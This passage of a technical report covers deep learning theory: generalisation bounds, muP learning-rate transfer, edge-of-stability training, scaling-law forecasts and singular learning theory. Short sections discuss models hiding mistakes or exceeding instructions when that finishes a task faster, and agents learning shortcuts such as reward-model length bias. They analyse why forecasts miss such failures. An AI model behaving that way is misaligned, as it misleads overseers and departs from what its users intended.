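Wilson is right that useful bounds exist for some real networks, so LawrenceC goes too far if he means that the whole approach is empty. But a bound obtained by compression may not cover the network that training produced. Deleting the noise weights from Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier would leave a compact one with a good bound, but the original classifier also generalises with those weights in place. Wilson also calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible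 solutions.

These bounds aren't predictions in this report's sense either, because computing them requires the finished network. Testing that network on 10,000 fresh labelled images is a more practical way to check it, and measures the test error to within about 1.2 points with the same 95% confidence. The bounds are mostly useful for explaining why a network that fits its data and compresses well should also do well on more data of that kind.

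### Rides unlike the records

All of these bounds assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. Each of the three taxi networks that fit the records but give different fares in the traffic jam can be stored in a very short file, so with enough records each has a small bound on its error. That bound is correct for rides of one kilometre and one minute. More records of ordinary rides would tighten the bound for all three networks, including the two that overcharge in the jam.

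## Learning rates: where theory already guides training

Even sceptics of deep learning theory accept that it has produced a practical method for setting the learning rate of large networks. The method addresses a problem that already appears in the taxi network, where a learning rate above 0.5 makes the error grow. If the network had 200 inputs instead of two, all equal to one on the recorded rides, each step would move 200 weights and the highest safe rate would fall to 0.005. At the earlier rate of 0.1, every step would multiply the error by −39.

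*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem in image classifiers with 256 to 8,192 units in each hidden layer (a layer between input and output). With the usual settings, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range. The best rate for the narrowest network worked very badly on the widest one or made training diverge. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, had the same problem.

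Developers could find a good learning rate by trying several on the large network, but for a model with billions of weights, each full trial costs as much as the final run. So they guessed the rate from small models, with results that Yang and colleagues call "hit-or-miss at best".

### How the rate should change with width

A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of the previous layer's n outputs by a weight and adds the results, h = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Developers commonly train language models with Adam, a version of gradient descent that divides each weight's slope by a running estimate of that slope's usual size. Each weight therefore moves by about the learning rate η per step, whether its slope is steep or shallow.

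The slope of the loss for wᵢ equals the slope for h multiplied by xᵢ. If a higher h would lower the loss, Adam therefore raises the weights with positive inputs and lowers the weights with negative ones. All of these changes push h up, and none cancel. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, the total change is

Δh ≈ η|x₁| + … + η|xₙ| ≈ ηn

The learning rate has to fall as 1/n to keep this change the same at every width. A developer who finds that 0.002 works best at width 256 should use 0.002 × 256/8,192 = 0.0000625 at width 8,192. h then changes by about 0.5 per step at both widths. At a rate of 0.002, h would change by about 16 per step in the wide network. The inputs from other examples only partly match the inputs behind the step, but the part that matches still adds up in proportion to n.

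At the start of training, the weights are random and their signs are unrelated to the inputs, so most of the terms cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Starting weights of size 1/√n therefore keep h steady as n grows. Engineers had long chosen starting weights this way, so problems appeared only once training began to change the weights.

Each kind of layer needs its own scaling. These are the rules for Adam, where n is the width of the hidden layers:

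| Weights | Starting size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | same at every width | same at every width |
| Between hidden layers | in proportion to 1/√n | in proportion to 1/n |
| Last hidden layer to output | in proportion to 1/n | in proportion to 1/n |

The usual settings apply one learning rate to all three kinds and start the output weights at 1/√n. In a wide network, lowering that rate enough for the other layers would leave the first hidden layer learning almost nothing, because each of its units has a fixed number of inputs and so takes steps that don't grow with width. A language model would then fail to learn useful word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens.

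Greg Yang and Edward Hu published the rules for ordinary gradient descent in 2021 under the name maximal update parameterisation, or muP. The 2022 paper extended the rules to Adam.

### Lazy networks and networks that learn features

In a very wide network, the starting size of the output weights can determine whether the network learns features at all. Simon and colleagues recount that theorists first studied infinitely wide networks with the 1/√n scaling and found that training barely changed the individual weights or the hidden activations. The output still changed a lot because the tiny changes added up across so many weights. Researchers now call such networks lazy.

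A lazy network behaves like a linear function of its weights, as the taxi network does. The neural tangent kernel then governs how it learns. For two inputs a and b, the kernel is

K(a, b) = sum over all weights of (slope of the output on a) × (slope of the output on b)

with both slopes measured at the start of training. In the taxi network the slopes are just the kilometres and the minutes. The kernel for two ordinary rides is 1×1 + 1×1 = 2, and for an ordinary ride and the ride in the jam it is 1×1 + 1×10 = 11. So when training on ordinary rides raises the ordinary fare by 2 cents, it raises the jam fare by 11 cents. This is why the network that started from zero charged 2 euros for one and 11 for the other.

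Because the kernel of a lazy network stays fixed, theorists can calculate how the network trains with a squared-error loss and accurately predict its average error on new data. But useful networks are mostly not lazy, because their hidden activations adapt to the data. Simon and colleagues note that the lazy theory often overestimates how many examples these networks need.

In the alternative limit, the output weights start at 1/n, so the output is close to zero at first and the hidden weights have to move much further to produce the right answers. Simon and colleagues reproduced a 2019 experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the network's output by 0.1, the weights of the 200 units grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved although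 the loss still fell, which shows that laziness depends on scale even at a modest width.

Yang and Hu considered every way of scaling the starting weights and learning rates by a power of the width. All of them lead to one of these two limits, except those that make training explode or achieve nothing. MuP is the scaling that lets the activations in every layer change as much as possible without growing out of control as the width increases. This gives a reason to copy hyperparameters from a narrow network to a wide one. If both approximate the same infinitely wide network, and that network has a best learning rate, then their best learning rates should be close to it.

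### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Yang and colleagues turned this into a procedure. They set up the large model in muP, tune a small version of it, and copy the hyperparameters to the large one. Their best-controlled test used a translation model with 40 million weights. With the same amount of computing, they could try five combinations of hyperparameters on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The median score was 35.33 after tuning the small model and 35.00 after tuning the full one. Tuning the small model helped mainly by making bad results less likely, since the 25th percentile was 35.27, compared with 33.62 for tuning the full model. When they copied hyperparameters from the small model under the usual settings instead of muP, training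 diverged.

They then tuned a larger language model, BERT-large, which has 350 million weights, by trying 256 combinations of hyperparameters on a model with 13 million. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once, and it reduced the test loss from 1.731, with the published hyperparameters, to 1.683.

The largest test was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. The researchers tuned hyperparameters on a model with 40 million weights, 168 times smaller, using 7% as much compute as the main training run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a baseline retrained with the original hyperparameters, and it performed about as well as the published GPT-3 with 13 billion weights. But the comparison was flawed. The baseline used a different attention mechanism by mistake, and the muP model needed higher numerical precision because it kept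 diverging. The result is good evidence that hyperparameters tuned on a small model can work well on a much larger one, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from them.

The theory also suggests that under muP, with fixed hyperparameters, a wider network should do at least as well as a narrower one throughout training. Yang and colleagues checked this on transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768. The prediction held except for a brief period, which they attribute to noise because they could run each width only once. Engineers can use the same check early in training to find mistakes in their code.

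Some hyperparameters don't transfer. The right amount of regularisation depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the network, so muP cannot set it from width alone. The same problem arises when fine-tuning on small datasets. In the language-model experiments, transfer also required the small model to be at least about 256 units wide and to train for about 5,000 steps.

It is harder to find out which laboratories use muP for their largest models. Yang and Hu did this work at Microsoft, which published the code. Their co-authors included Jakub Pachocki, who became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024. People at leading laboratories clearly knew the method early, but that doesn't show how they train their models now.

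### Why a narrow network is good enough

Yang and colleagues pointed out that their success was puzzling. The small network must be wide enough that its best learning rate has stopped changing as width grows, but if its loss had also stopped changing, nobody would need the large network. The theory of infinite width predicts the value that the best rate approaches, but not how wide a network must be to get close to it.

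In *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, Hayou (2025) gave what he describes as the first proof that the best learning rate in muP approaches a constant above zero as the width grows. The proof covers deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear functions between them. With the usual settings, the best rate in these networks falls towards zero. For the first step on a single example with inputs of typical size 1, the constant in muP is 1/L, where L is the number of layers being trained. The best rate at width n differs from this constant by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

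*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) shows that convergence alone doesn't make the method worthwhile. It compares the gap between a network's best loss and the best loss at infinite width with the extra loss from training a very wide network at the narrow network's best learning rate. Near the wide network's best rate, this extra loss grows with the square of the distance from that rate.

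Suppose a tenfold increase in width reduces the first gap tenfold and brings the best rate ten times closer to its final value. The penalty then falls a hundredfold and soon hardly matters. If the best rate came only about three times closer, the penalty would fall no faster than the first gap. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, in that case, tuning a small model would be no more efficient than tuning at the final width when the computing budget is very large.

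They also built an example in which learning-rate transfer fails under muP. A two-layer network learned an artificial function, and the best learning rate changed abruptly at width 8,192. A rate tuned on narrower networks would have been clearly worse than the best rate for the wider ones. The method's success therefore depends on the data and the optimiser as well as the scaling.

To explain why the best learning rate for a narrow network usually works for a wider one, Ghosh and colleagues trained language models of increasing width and separated the few directions in each training step that lowered the loss most from all the others. These leading directions, which correspond to easy examples, accounted for most of the fall in loss and contributed nearly the same amount at every width. Wider models gained mainly from the remaining directions, which correspond to hard examples, especially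 late in training. Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that the leading directions largely determine the best learning rate, which would explain why it changes little with width.

The pattern was much weaker with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts whole matrices of weights together, because Muon spread the fall in loss over many directions. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that the best learning rates for Shampoo and SOAP, two other matrix optimisers, drifted with width under muP. It traces one failure to behaviour of finite networks that the infinite-width limit doesn't capture. Splitting each matrix into blocks of fixed size, or directly normalising the update size, mostly fixed the problem. Even without these fixes, learning rates transferred better under muP than under the usual settings.

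Hayou also notes that other researchers have had mixed results with muP on language models and image generators. Networks can also grow in depth as well as width. For depth, Simon and colleagues describe two candidate rules, which divide each layer's contribution by the number of layers or by the square root of that number. Transformers trained under the two rules reach qualitatively different solutions, and it isn't yet clear which rule's large-depth limit matters more. The right learning rate also depends on the batch size, the number of examples used in each step. With ordinary gradient descent on random batches, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves training nearly unchanged. For optimisers like Adam, theorists have argued that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size.

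### Training at the edge of stability

MuP transfers a good learning rate from one network to another, but it doesn't explain what the rate does during training. On a loss of constant curvature S, gradient descent with learning rate η overshoots by more at each step if S exceeds 2/η. The taxi network's loss has a curvature of 4 in its steepest direction, so the limit is η = 0.5.

In a deep network the curvature changes as the weights move. Its largest value, called the sharpness, tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η, where training should fail according to the taxi calculation. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens instead. The weights start to bounce from side to side along the sharpest direction, and the loss goes up for a while. Then the sharpness drops below 2/η, the bouncing dies down,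 and the cycle starts again. The loss falls over the long run while the sharpness hovers around 2/η, a regime known as the edge of stability.

A toy loss with two weights, ½yx², shows why the sharpness drops. It describes a valley, where x is the position across it and y is the curvature of its walls. Suppose x bounces between 0.1 and −0.1. The slope in x is yx, which changes sign with every bounce and averages out. The slope in y is ½x², which is 0.005 on both sides, so every bounce reduces y and moves the weights towards a flatter part of the valley.

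Cohen and colleagues average out the bouncing and describe the smooth path that remains. When a single direction is unstable, the path follows

dw/dt = −η [ ∇L + ½σ² ∇S ]

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the bounces. Without the second term, the equation describes gradient flow, the path that gradient descent takes when its steps are extremely small. The second term penalizes curvature. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at 2/η when it would otherwise rise, so σ² can be calculated instead of fitted to the data. The resulting path is called a central flow, and a more general version handles several unstable directions.

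To test it, they ran real training and the central flow from the same starting weights. They used six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and the sequence model Mamba, on a subset of CIFAR-10 or an artificial sorting task. In one run, they trained a vision transformer with η = 0.01, and the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps. After that, real training moved steadily away from gradient flow but stayed close to the central flow. The theory also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the average size of the bounces, although the bounces look erratic in any single stretch of training. Across the experiments, the plotted distance between the real weights and the central flow generally stayed small and was much smaller than the distance to gradient flow.

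The match gets worse at high learning rates and after large spikes in the loss. Errors are also more common with cross-entropy, the loss normally used for language models, than with squared error. The experiments cover only full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole dataset. Large models train on random batches, and Cohen and colleagues leave a central flow for that case as an open problem. They expect the theory to hold for larger networks but couldn't test this, because calculating the flow takes far more computation than ordinary training.

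So nobody can use a central flow to forecast a large training run with little compute, but it does explain what the learning rate controls. A higher rate moves the weights faster along the path and changes the path by keeping the weights out of regions where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. With RMSProp, an optimiser similar to Adam, the curvature penalty speeds up training. When Cohen and colleagues removed this penalty from their equations, the weights drifted into sharper regions, where RMSProp takes smaller steps.

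### What the success is worth

Critics of learning mechanics object that engineers could have found muP without much theory. The derivation above supports them, since it needs little more than addition. Yang and colleagues use a linear network with one hidden layer to show how the usual settings fail after a single step. A laboratory could also measure the best learning rate at several small widths and extrapolate to larger ones.

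Simple scaling arguments are easier to trust once someone has worked out which one is right. The 1/√n rule is simple, but engineers applied it where it doesn't hold. Transformers decide which tokens to attend to by multiplying two lists of d numbers entry by entry and adding the results, and the standard design divides the sum by √d. This is correct if the lists are unrelated, as they are before training. Training makes them related, so the sum grows in proportion to d, and muP divides by d instead. Extrapolating a trend in the best overall learning rate would not have revealed this or shown that different layers need different rates. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the widest transformers with the usual settings did worse than those using muP, even after separate tuning.

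Theory deserves less credit for the method's reliability. Years before anyone had a proof, even for linear networks, experiments showed that the best rate settles early enough to be useful. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this gap and also write that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Critics add that engineers they have spoken to have not found such theories useful for language models, and that the field mostly explains results experimenters already had. The second criticism does not apply to muP, which predicts where the best learning rate of an untrained network will lie, and this prediction is easy to check.

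A more serious limitation is that muP controls the size of activations and of their changes, not what the network learns to do with them. The rules in the table depend on widths but not on data, so a developer would use the same rules to train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to comply with them. In the taxi network, the run that started from u = v = 0 reaches the same weights at any learning rate below 0.5, and so gives the same 11-euro fare in the jam.

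The learning rate changes the path a deep network takes during training, so it can affect how well the finished model generalises and how robust it is. Central flows describe this change in path precisely for full-batch training, but Simon and colleagues say it is still an open problem how the change affects what the network finally learns. An engineer who raises the learning rate can therefore expect training to keep to flatter regions, but cannot calculate whether the resulting model will behave better.

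## Scaling laws: predicting loss and predicting abilities

Developers who cannot calculate how a model will behave can still forecast its loss, sometimes from training runs thousands of times smaller. They use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of networks of different sizes. For language models, the most widely used one is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. Researchers fit the constants E, A, B, a and b to measured losses.

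Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute is C ≈ 6ND. With compute fixed, a larger network must be trained on less text. At the best split, making the network 1% larger would lower the loss as much as adding 1% more text, so aA/N^a = bB/D^b. As compute grows, both terms shrink in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)). If a and b were both 0.3, ten times as much compute would reduce the part of the loss above E by 29%, and a developer with a hundred times as much compute should train a network ten times larger on ten times as much text.

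Errors in the exponents can lead developers to waste a lot of compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the two most influential studies contradicted each other. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than data, so developers trained early language models on too little text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. Other researchers later traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count and how carefully to tune hyperparameters.

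### From small runs to a large one

Suppose a developer trains three small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and measures losses of 3.50, 3.10 and 2.78. The loss falls by 0.40 and then by 0.32, which is 80% of the previous fall. If every further tenfold increase also gives 80% of the previous fall, the loss will level off at 1.50. The third model's loss is 1.28 above that floor. After four more tenfold increases, a model with 10,000 times the third model's compute should have a loss 1.28 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.52 above the floor, or about 2.02.

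If the third measurement had been 2.79 instead of 2.78, the same calculation would have given 2.11. An error of 0.01 in one small run therefore changes the forecast by more than 0.08, so developers need many runs and very consistent training. Lourie and colleagues showed that fitting a law also requires thorough tuning. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they couldn't fit a usable law. With 64 combinations they could, and with 256 the law was accurate.

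Small models need careful tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Large models' tolerance for a slightly wrong learning rate may also help explain why methods such as muP work as well as they do.

### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run started, and without using any results from it, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal codebase. The report's graph shows a close match between the prediction and the result. But OpenAI withheld the model's size, the amount of compute and the composition of the data, so outsiders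 cannot repeat the forecast.

OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would solve the Python programming problems in HumanEval. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that solve a problem) from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company registered these predictions before training finished. It reports that they were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

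OpenAI's example of an ability that remained hard to predict was Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90% chance of losing 100 euros and a 10% chance of winning 10 is a bad one, even if it happens to win. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the prompt contains solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so judging by the odds and judging by the outcome fit the examples equally well. Models generally started near chance and fell below it at around 10²² training operations, as if they had become better at picking up the wrong rule. GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI doesn't say that it registered a forecast for this task, but anyone who extended the curve from the smaller models would have got the direction wrong.

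OpenAI said it planned to register predictions of various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped that other developers would do the same. Meta published a forecasting method with its Llama 3 models in 2024. The method first used compute to predict how much probability a model would give to the correct choice in a multiple-choice test, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that probability into a score. The most thorough study from a developer since then is Apple's, which covers models trained for research.

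### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Suppose a task needs a 20-token answer with every token correct, and a model gets each token right independently with the same probability.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per token has learned a great deal, but it would more likely than not still score zero on a test with 50 questions. The smaller improvement from 90% to 95% triples the score. Someone who saw only the scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

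Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that such abilities can't be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that these abilities often seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that all-or-nothing metrics produce apparent jumps, while metrics that give partial credit show smooth and predictable progress.

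The table supports Schaeffer and colleagues in the case it covers. A developer who measured accuracy per token in small models could extrapolate it and raise the result to the 20th power. But that requires knowing which smaller quantity to measure and how it combines into the result people care about, and most real tasks do not break down so neatly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) accepts that better metrics smoothed out some of the claimed jumps, but notes that other studies doubt how general this is. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) considers the conclusion "less robust than it seems". Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only once the pre-training loss falls below a tipping point, even when measured with continuous metrics. They proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size. A scaling law can indicate when a model will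 reach a given loss, but finding the tipping point requires observing a model that has already passed it.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend on the probability that a model gives to each wrong answer, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a model gives the right one of four choices a probability of 30%. If it splits the other 70% evenly, each wrong choice gets about 23% and the model answers correctly. If one wrong choice gets 40%, the model answers incorrectly. So even an exact forecast of the right answer's probability isn't enough to predict the score.

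### How often benchmark forecasts work

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study rose in a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They did on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to use, or jumped suddenly.

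The regular cases also depended on experimental details. When two research groups tested models on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, one group's results followed a clean law and the other's rose and fell. Their setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On a reading test called CoQA, which training dataset seemed better depended on whether the analysts measured loss on web pages or on computer code. Lourie and colleagues caution in the 2025 analysis that they reused other people's models and that better methods may still make these laws reliable.

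Apple's study gives a more favourable picture. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They skipped the loss and predicted accuracy Q directly from compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q. A model that starts at 2.6% accuracy then goes to 16%, 40%, 63% and 80%. Accuracy rises slowly and then rapidly, much like the curves people call emergent, even though the formula contains no break.

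They fitted the formula to smaller runs on 12 popular benchmarks and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. It was largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points. The two-stage method, which uses compute to predict a measure such as the loss and then uses that measure to predict accuracy, did worse because its errors compounded.

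The two results are compatible. Apple's researchers trained all their models by a consistent recipe, chose well-known benchmarks and extrapolated by less than a factor of ten. When fitting the formula, they also left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores are noisy. These choices are reasonable for planning a training run, but they exclude the cases that worry people most, in which no small model has yet shown the ability and forecasters have no data to fit. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast had the same limit, since it covered only problems that the smaller models solved at least occasionally.

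Forecasts can also improve without any gain in understanding. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to extend the accuracy curves of other networks. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for conventional S-shaped scaling laws. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data. The network is useful for prediction, but it doesn't explain why a curve bends, and its own workings would also need explaining.

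All these methods work best for models that have only been pre-trained. As *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out, instruction tuning and similar steps can change scores substantially without using more pre-training compute, so models that used about the same compute can score very differently. Anyone making a forecast before pre-training therefore has to assume something about what the developer will do afterwards.

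### Fitted curves and derived exponents

Scaling laws allow predictions in the sense used here, and they give developers some control, because developers can use them to decide how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. They can also help with design. Lourie and colleagues used their small models to study where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep activations at a steady size. They found that placing them before each block works better as models grow, a conclusion the field had taken years to reach.

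But researchers fitted these laws to data rather than deriving them from a theory. Simon and colleagues compare them to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which described regularities that scientists explained only later. They say nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. Proposed explanations involve the dimensionality of the data, the way networks pack many features into the same activations, and power laws hidden in the tasks. The exponent may also depend on the architecture and the optimiser. Simon and colleagues list predicting exponents in advance as one of ten open problems, and suggest it as a decisive test for any theory of scaling.

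Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, tried to pass that test for one exponent, which describes how fast the loss falls with more data when network size is not a constraint. They started from two measurable properties of text. First, a longer context makes the next token easier to predict, with diminishing returns. For an ideal reader who sees the previous n tokens, the gap between the remaining uncertainty and its floor shrinks as n^−γ. Second, the correlation between tokens n places apart fades as n^−β.

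A model has to learn these correlations from a limited sample. In a dataset of P tokens, pure coincidence produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P, so the model can detect a real one only if it is larger than that. Setting n^−β equal to P^−1/2 gives the longest distance over which the model can learn anything:

n* ≈ P^(1/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues then assume that a deep network quickly learns to make good use of every token within this distance. Its remaining loss is then the uncertainty of an ideal predictor that sees only n* tokens. The part of this loss above the floor falls as (n*)^−γ, and therefore as P^(−γ/(2β)).

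They measured γ and β on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written children's stories, and on articles from Wikipedia.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Cut in excess loss from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 35% |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 28% |

They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text and fitted the exponents of the loss curves. On Wikipedia, the 95% range of the fitted exponent overlapped the predicted range when they used all eight points of the curve. On TinyStories, the ranges overlapped when they used up to the first ten of twelve points. The theory should fail at the far end of the curve, where the learnable distance approaches the longest context the model can read. The researchers also rescaled the loss curves for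 different context lengths by the two measured exponents, and the curves collapsed onto a single one, which is less likely to happen by chance than agreement on one number.

The measurements depend on training more than the formula suggests. Nobody can count every possible context of 20 tokens, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of a model already trained on a lot of the text. Different architectures gave consistent values, which is good evidence that γ is a property of the text. Still, someone has to train one good model before predicting how others will improve with data. For Wikipedia, they also had to choose a range over which to measure β, because the correlations fade at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that.

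In these experiments the learnable distance reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and handle contexts of more than 100,000. The derivation leaves out network size and compute, and it doesn't predict the loss curve's floor or starting height. The exponent it does predict is too uncertain for long forecasts. With 10,000 times as much Wikipedia text, the predicted excess loss ranges from 22% to 34% of its starting value. A developer with a few small runs would get better forecasts by fitting a curve to them.

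It is also unclear whether power laws in language cause the power laws in loss. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues, who found power-law scaling in networks trained on random walks through graphs, even though the data had no explicit power law. The derivation may therefore explain the exponent for text without explaining why power-law loss curves are so common. Its value for control is also mostly potential so far. If the exponent depends only on the data for a broad class of architectures, changing the architecture within that class would shift the curve without making it steeper, and developers could stop searching that class for a steeper curve.

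### Honesty and obedience

Even a perfect forecast of GPT-4's exam scores would have missed changes in its behavior. OpenAI tested the model on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and both versions did equally well on average. But OpenAI also says that training after pre-training made the model more factual and more likely to behave as intended.

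Loss forecasts are even less informative about dispositions such as honesty or staying within instructions. The pre-training loss rewards a model for predicting text written by both truthful people and liars, so a better predictor has to be good at continuing both kinds. The loss is also an average, so rare failures barely change it. Suppose one token in a million decides whether a model admits a mistake or hides it. If the model's probability for the honest token drops from 90% to 10%, the average loss rises by about 0.000002, which is far too small a change for any published scaling law to predict.

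Lourie and colleagues rely on the finding that models with the same pre-training data and the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or hyperparameters. This is some evidence against the worry that equal loss hides large differences, at least for abilities that benchmarks measure. But a model that can follow an instruction may still not follow it when another course of action would finish the task faster. Among the levels that Simon and colleagues distinguish, a model's personality and goals are the farthest from learning mechanics.

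Developers could try to forecast dispositions by scoring small models on tests of honesty or obedience and extrapolating the trend. Such trends can reverse, as the one on Hindsight Neglect did. The small models may also have had no opportunity to misbehave. A model too weak to carry out a long task on its own cannot exceed its instructions halfway through, so the small runs would contain no such failures to extrapolate from.

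## Choosing training data to decide what a network learns

Developers who cannot predict what a network will learn may still be able to determine it by choosing the training data. Adding rides in traffic jams to the taxi network's records determined the fares it predicted for such rides, but this worked only because the developer already knew about jams and the right fares. In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet instead use singular learning theory (SLT) to try to calculate which changes to the training data should produce the kind of generalisation they want. Their experiments therefore directly test whether a theory can give developers control over what a network learns.

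### How much room a solution has

SLT describes learning as Bayesian inference, which starts by spreading probability over all parameter settings. It then multiplies each setting's share by the probability that the setting gives to the training data. For a setting with average loss L on n training examples, that probability is e^(−nL), if the loss is the usual one for language models. Rescaling the shares so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior.

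How much of the posterior lies near a solution depends on how low the loss is there and on how much room there is around it, which is what the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures. Take all the nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's own. When ε is small and one halves it, the volume of this region shrinks by a factor of 2^λ. Here are three examples with two weights:

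| Loss near the solution | Settings within ε | Volume left after halving ε | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v², an ordinary bowl | a disc with area πε | 50% | 1 |
| (u + v − 2)², the taxi valley | a strip with width in proportion to √ε | 71% | 1/2 |
| u⁴ + v⁴, a bowl with a flatter bottom | a rounded square with area in proportion to √ε | 71% | 1/2 |

λ is half the number of weights when there is a single best setting at the bottom of an ordinary bowl. Statisticians call models that don't fit this description singular. Deep networks are singular, and their λ can be much lower. The bowl with the flatter bottom also has a single best setting, but its λ is the same as the valley's, so λ depends on more than the number of directions in which the weights can move freely.

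### Why the worse fit can win

With n examples, the data can hardly distinguish between settings whose average losses differ by less than about 1/n. A solution therefore collects probability from a region with ε ≈ 1/n, whose volume is in proportion to n^(−λ). Its share of the posterior is roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

plus smaller corrections. The solution with the lowest free energy gets the largest share.

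Suppose training could lead to either the solution a developer intended or a shortcut. The shortcut's loss is 0.01 higher, but its LLC is 20 lower.

| Examples (n) | Shortcut's penalty for its higher loss, 0.01n | Shortcut's advantage from its lower LLC, 20 ln n | Lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | shortcut |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | shortcut |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | about equal |
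| 50,000 | 500 | 216 | intended solution |

Bayesian inference gives more probability to the shortcut than to the intended solution up to about 19,800 examples, even though the intended solution fits better. More data reverses this, because n, the number of examples, grows faster than ln n.

If both solutions have the same loss, the nL terms cancel, and the odds in favour of the solution with the lower LLC grow as n raised to the difference between the coefficients. With a difference of 1 and a million examples, the odds are about a million to one. SLT researchers call this internal model selection. If a network has learned an unwanted rule that fits the data perfectly and has a lower LLC than the intended rule, collecting more of the same data strengthens the preference for the unwanted rule.

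Wang and Murfet suggest that this could explain some known failures. An agent rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that is usually in a corner might learn to go to the corner instead, possibly because that is simpler to represent, even though it earns slightly less reward. A network that scores answers might learn to prefer longer ones because judging quality carefully takes more complex machinery. These are hypotheses, and nobody has measured the LLCs in these cases. But a solution's LLC depends on the training data, so a developer could try to prevent such failures by looking for data that raise the LLC of the unwanted solution.

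### Running the response backwards

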